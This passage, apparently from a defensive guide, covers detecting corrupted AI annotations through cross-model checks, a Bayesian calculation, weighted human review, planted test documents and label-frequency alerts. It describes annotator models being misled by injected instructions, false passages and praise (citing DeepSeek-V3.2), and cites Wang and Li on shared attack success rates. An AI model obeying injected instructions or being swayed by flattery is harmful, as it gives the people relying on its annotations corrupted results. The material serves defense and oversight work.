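This tracing starts after someone notices a problem. To find problems earlier, a company could have a different model re-annotate a sample of documents. This can reveal faults specific to the first model, such as DeepSeek-V3.2's susceptibility to praise, and any disagreement between the two sets of annotations is a good reason to look at the document.

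Agreement is much less informative when both models read the same corrupted text. Suppose 1% of annotations are corrupted. The models agree on 95% of the sound annotations and 90% of the corrupted ones, because the hidden claim or false instruction usually affects both. Among the annotations on which they agree, the corrupted share is

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.95%,

so the second model has barely reduced the risk. If it instead read an image of the page, and agreed with only 10% of the corrupted annotations, the share would fall to about 0.11%. Changing what the second model reads can therefore matter more than changing the model.

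The 90% figure is an assumption, but models do often fail together. Wang and colleagues tried the same kinds of attack on 12 models from six developers, and none resisted all of them. Injected instructions succeeded between 38% and 86% of the time, and false passages between 40% and 86%. Those models are now old, but the newer ones in Li's controlled test also failed together. The second model would need the signed contract to catch a false notice period printed on the page.

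### Sampling, planted tests and alerts

Human reviewers can compare the annotations with the page and with other documents, but they can't read everything. Reviewing a random sample is useful for measuring common errors but is a poor way to find rare attacks. If 10 of 100,000 documents are hostile, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including at least one of them.

Reviewers should therefore spend more time on annotations that could do more damage, such as a label that controls access or a score of 4 for an outside supplier's contract guide. They might read half of these and 1% of the rest. To estimate total errors, the company would count each error in the first group as two and each error in the second as 100. Reviewers should also choose their own score before seeing the annotator's, so that a plausible 4 doesn't influence them.

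The company can plant test documents for which it knows the right answer. It can also rerun its comparison of clean and altered documents whenever someone changes the extractor, model or prompt. Even if 60 independent tests produce no successful attack, the true success rate could still be about 5%.

The company can test its repairs in the same way. It could upload a document with a harmless invented fact to a separate copy of the system, let the software merge it into the graph, and then delete it. Testers should then search for the exact wording and also ask indirect questions whose answers depend on the invented fact, because the search alone wouldn't be enough.

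Alerts on label frequencies can catch attacks that affect many documents. Suppose 10% of suppliers' guides normally receive a 4, and 200 guides arrive in a month. About 20 should get a 4, and ordinary variation would rarely take the number above 33. An alert set at that level would not reliably catch a single false 4. Separate counts for each supplier are more sensitive. If Calder uploaded 20 guides and the normal rate applied, the chance of eight or more receiving a 4 would be about 1 in 2,400.

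Calder might write better guides than other suppliers, so an alert should lead to a review rather than an automatic penalty. A sudden rise across all suppliers is more likely to come from a new model or prompt, which the company can check using the version fields in the provenance record.
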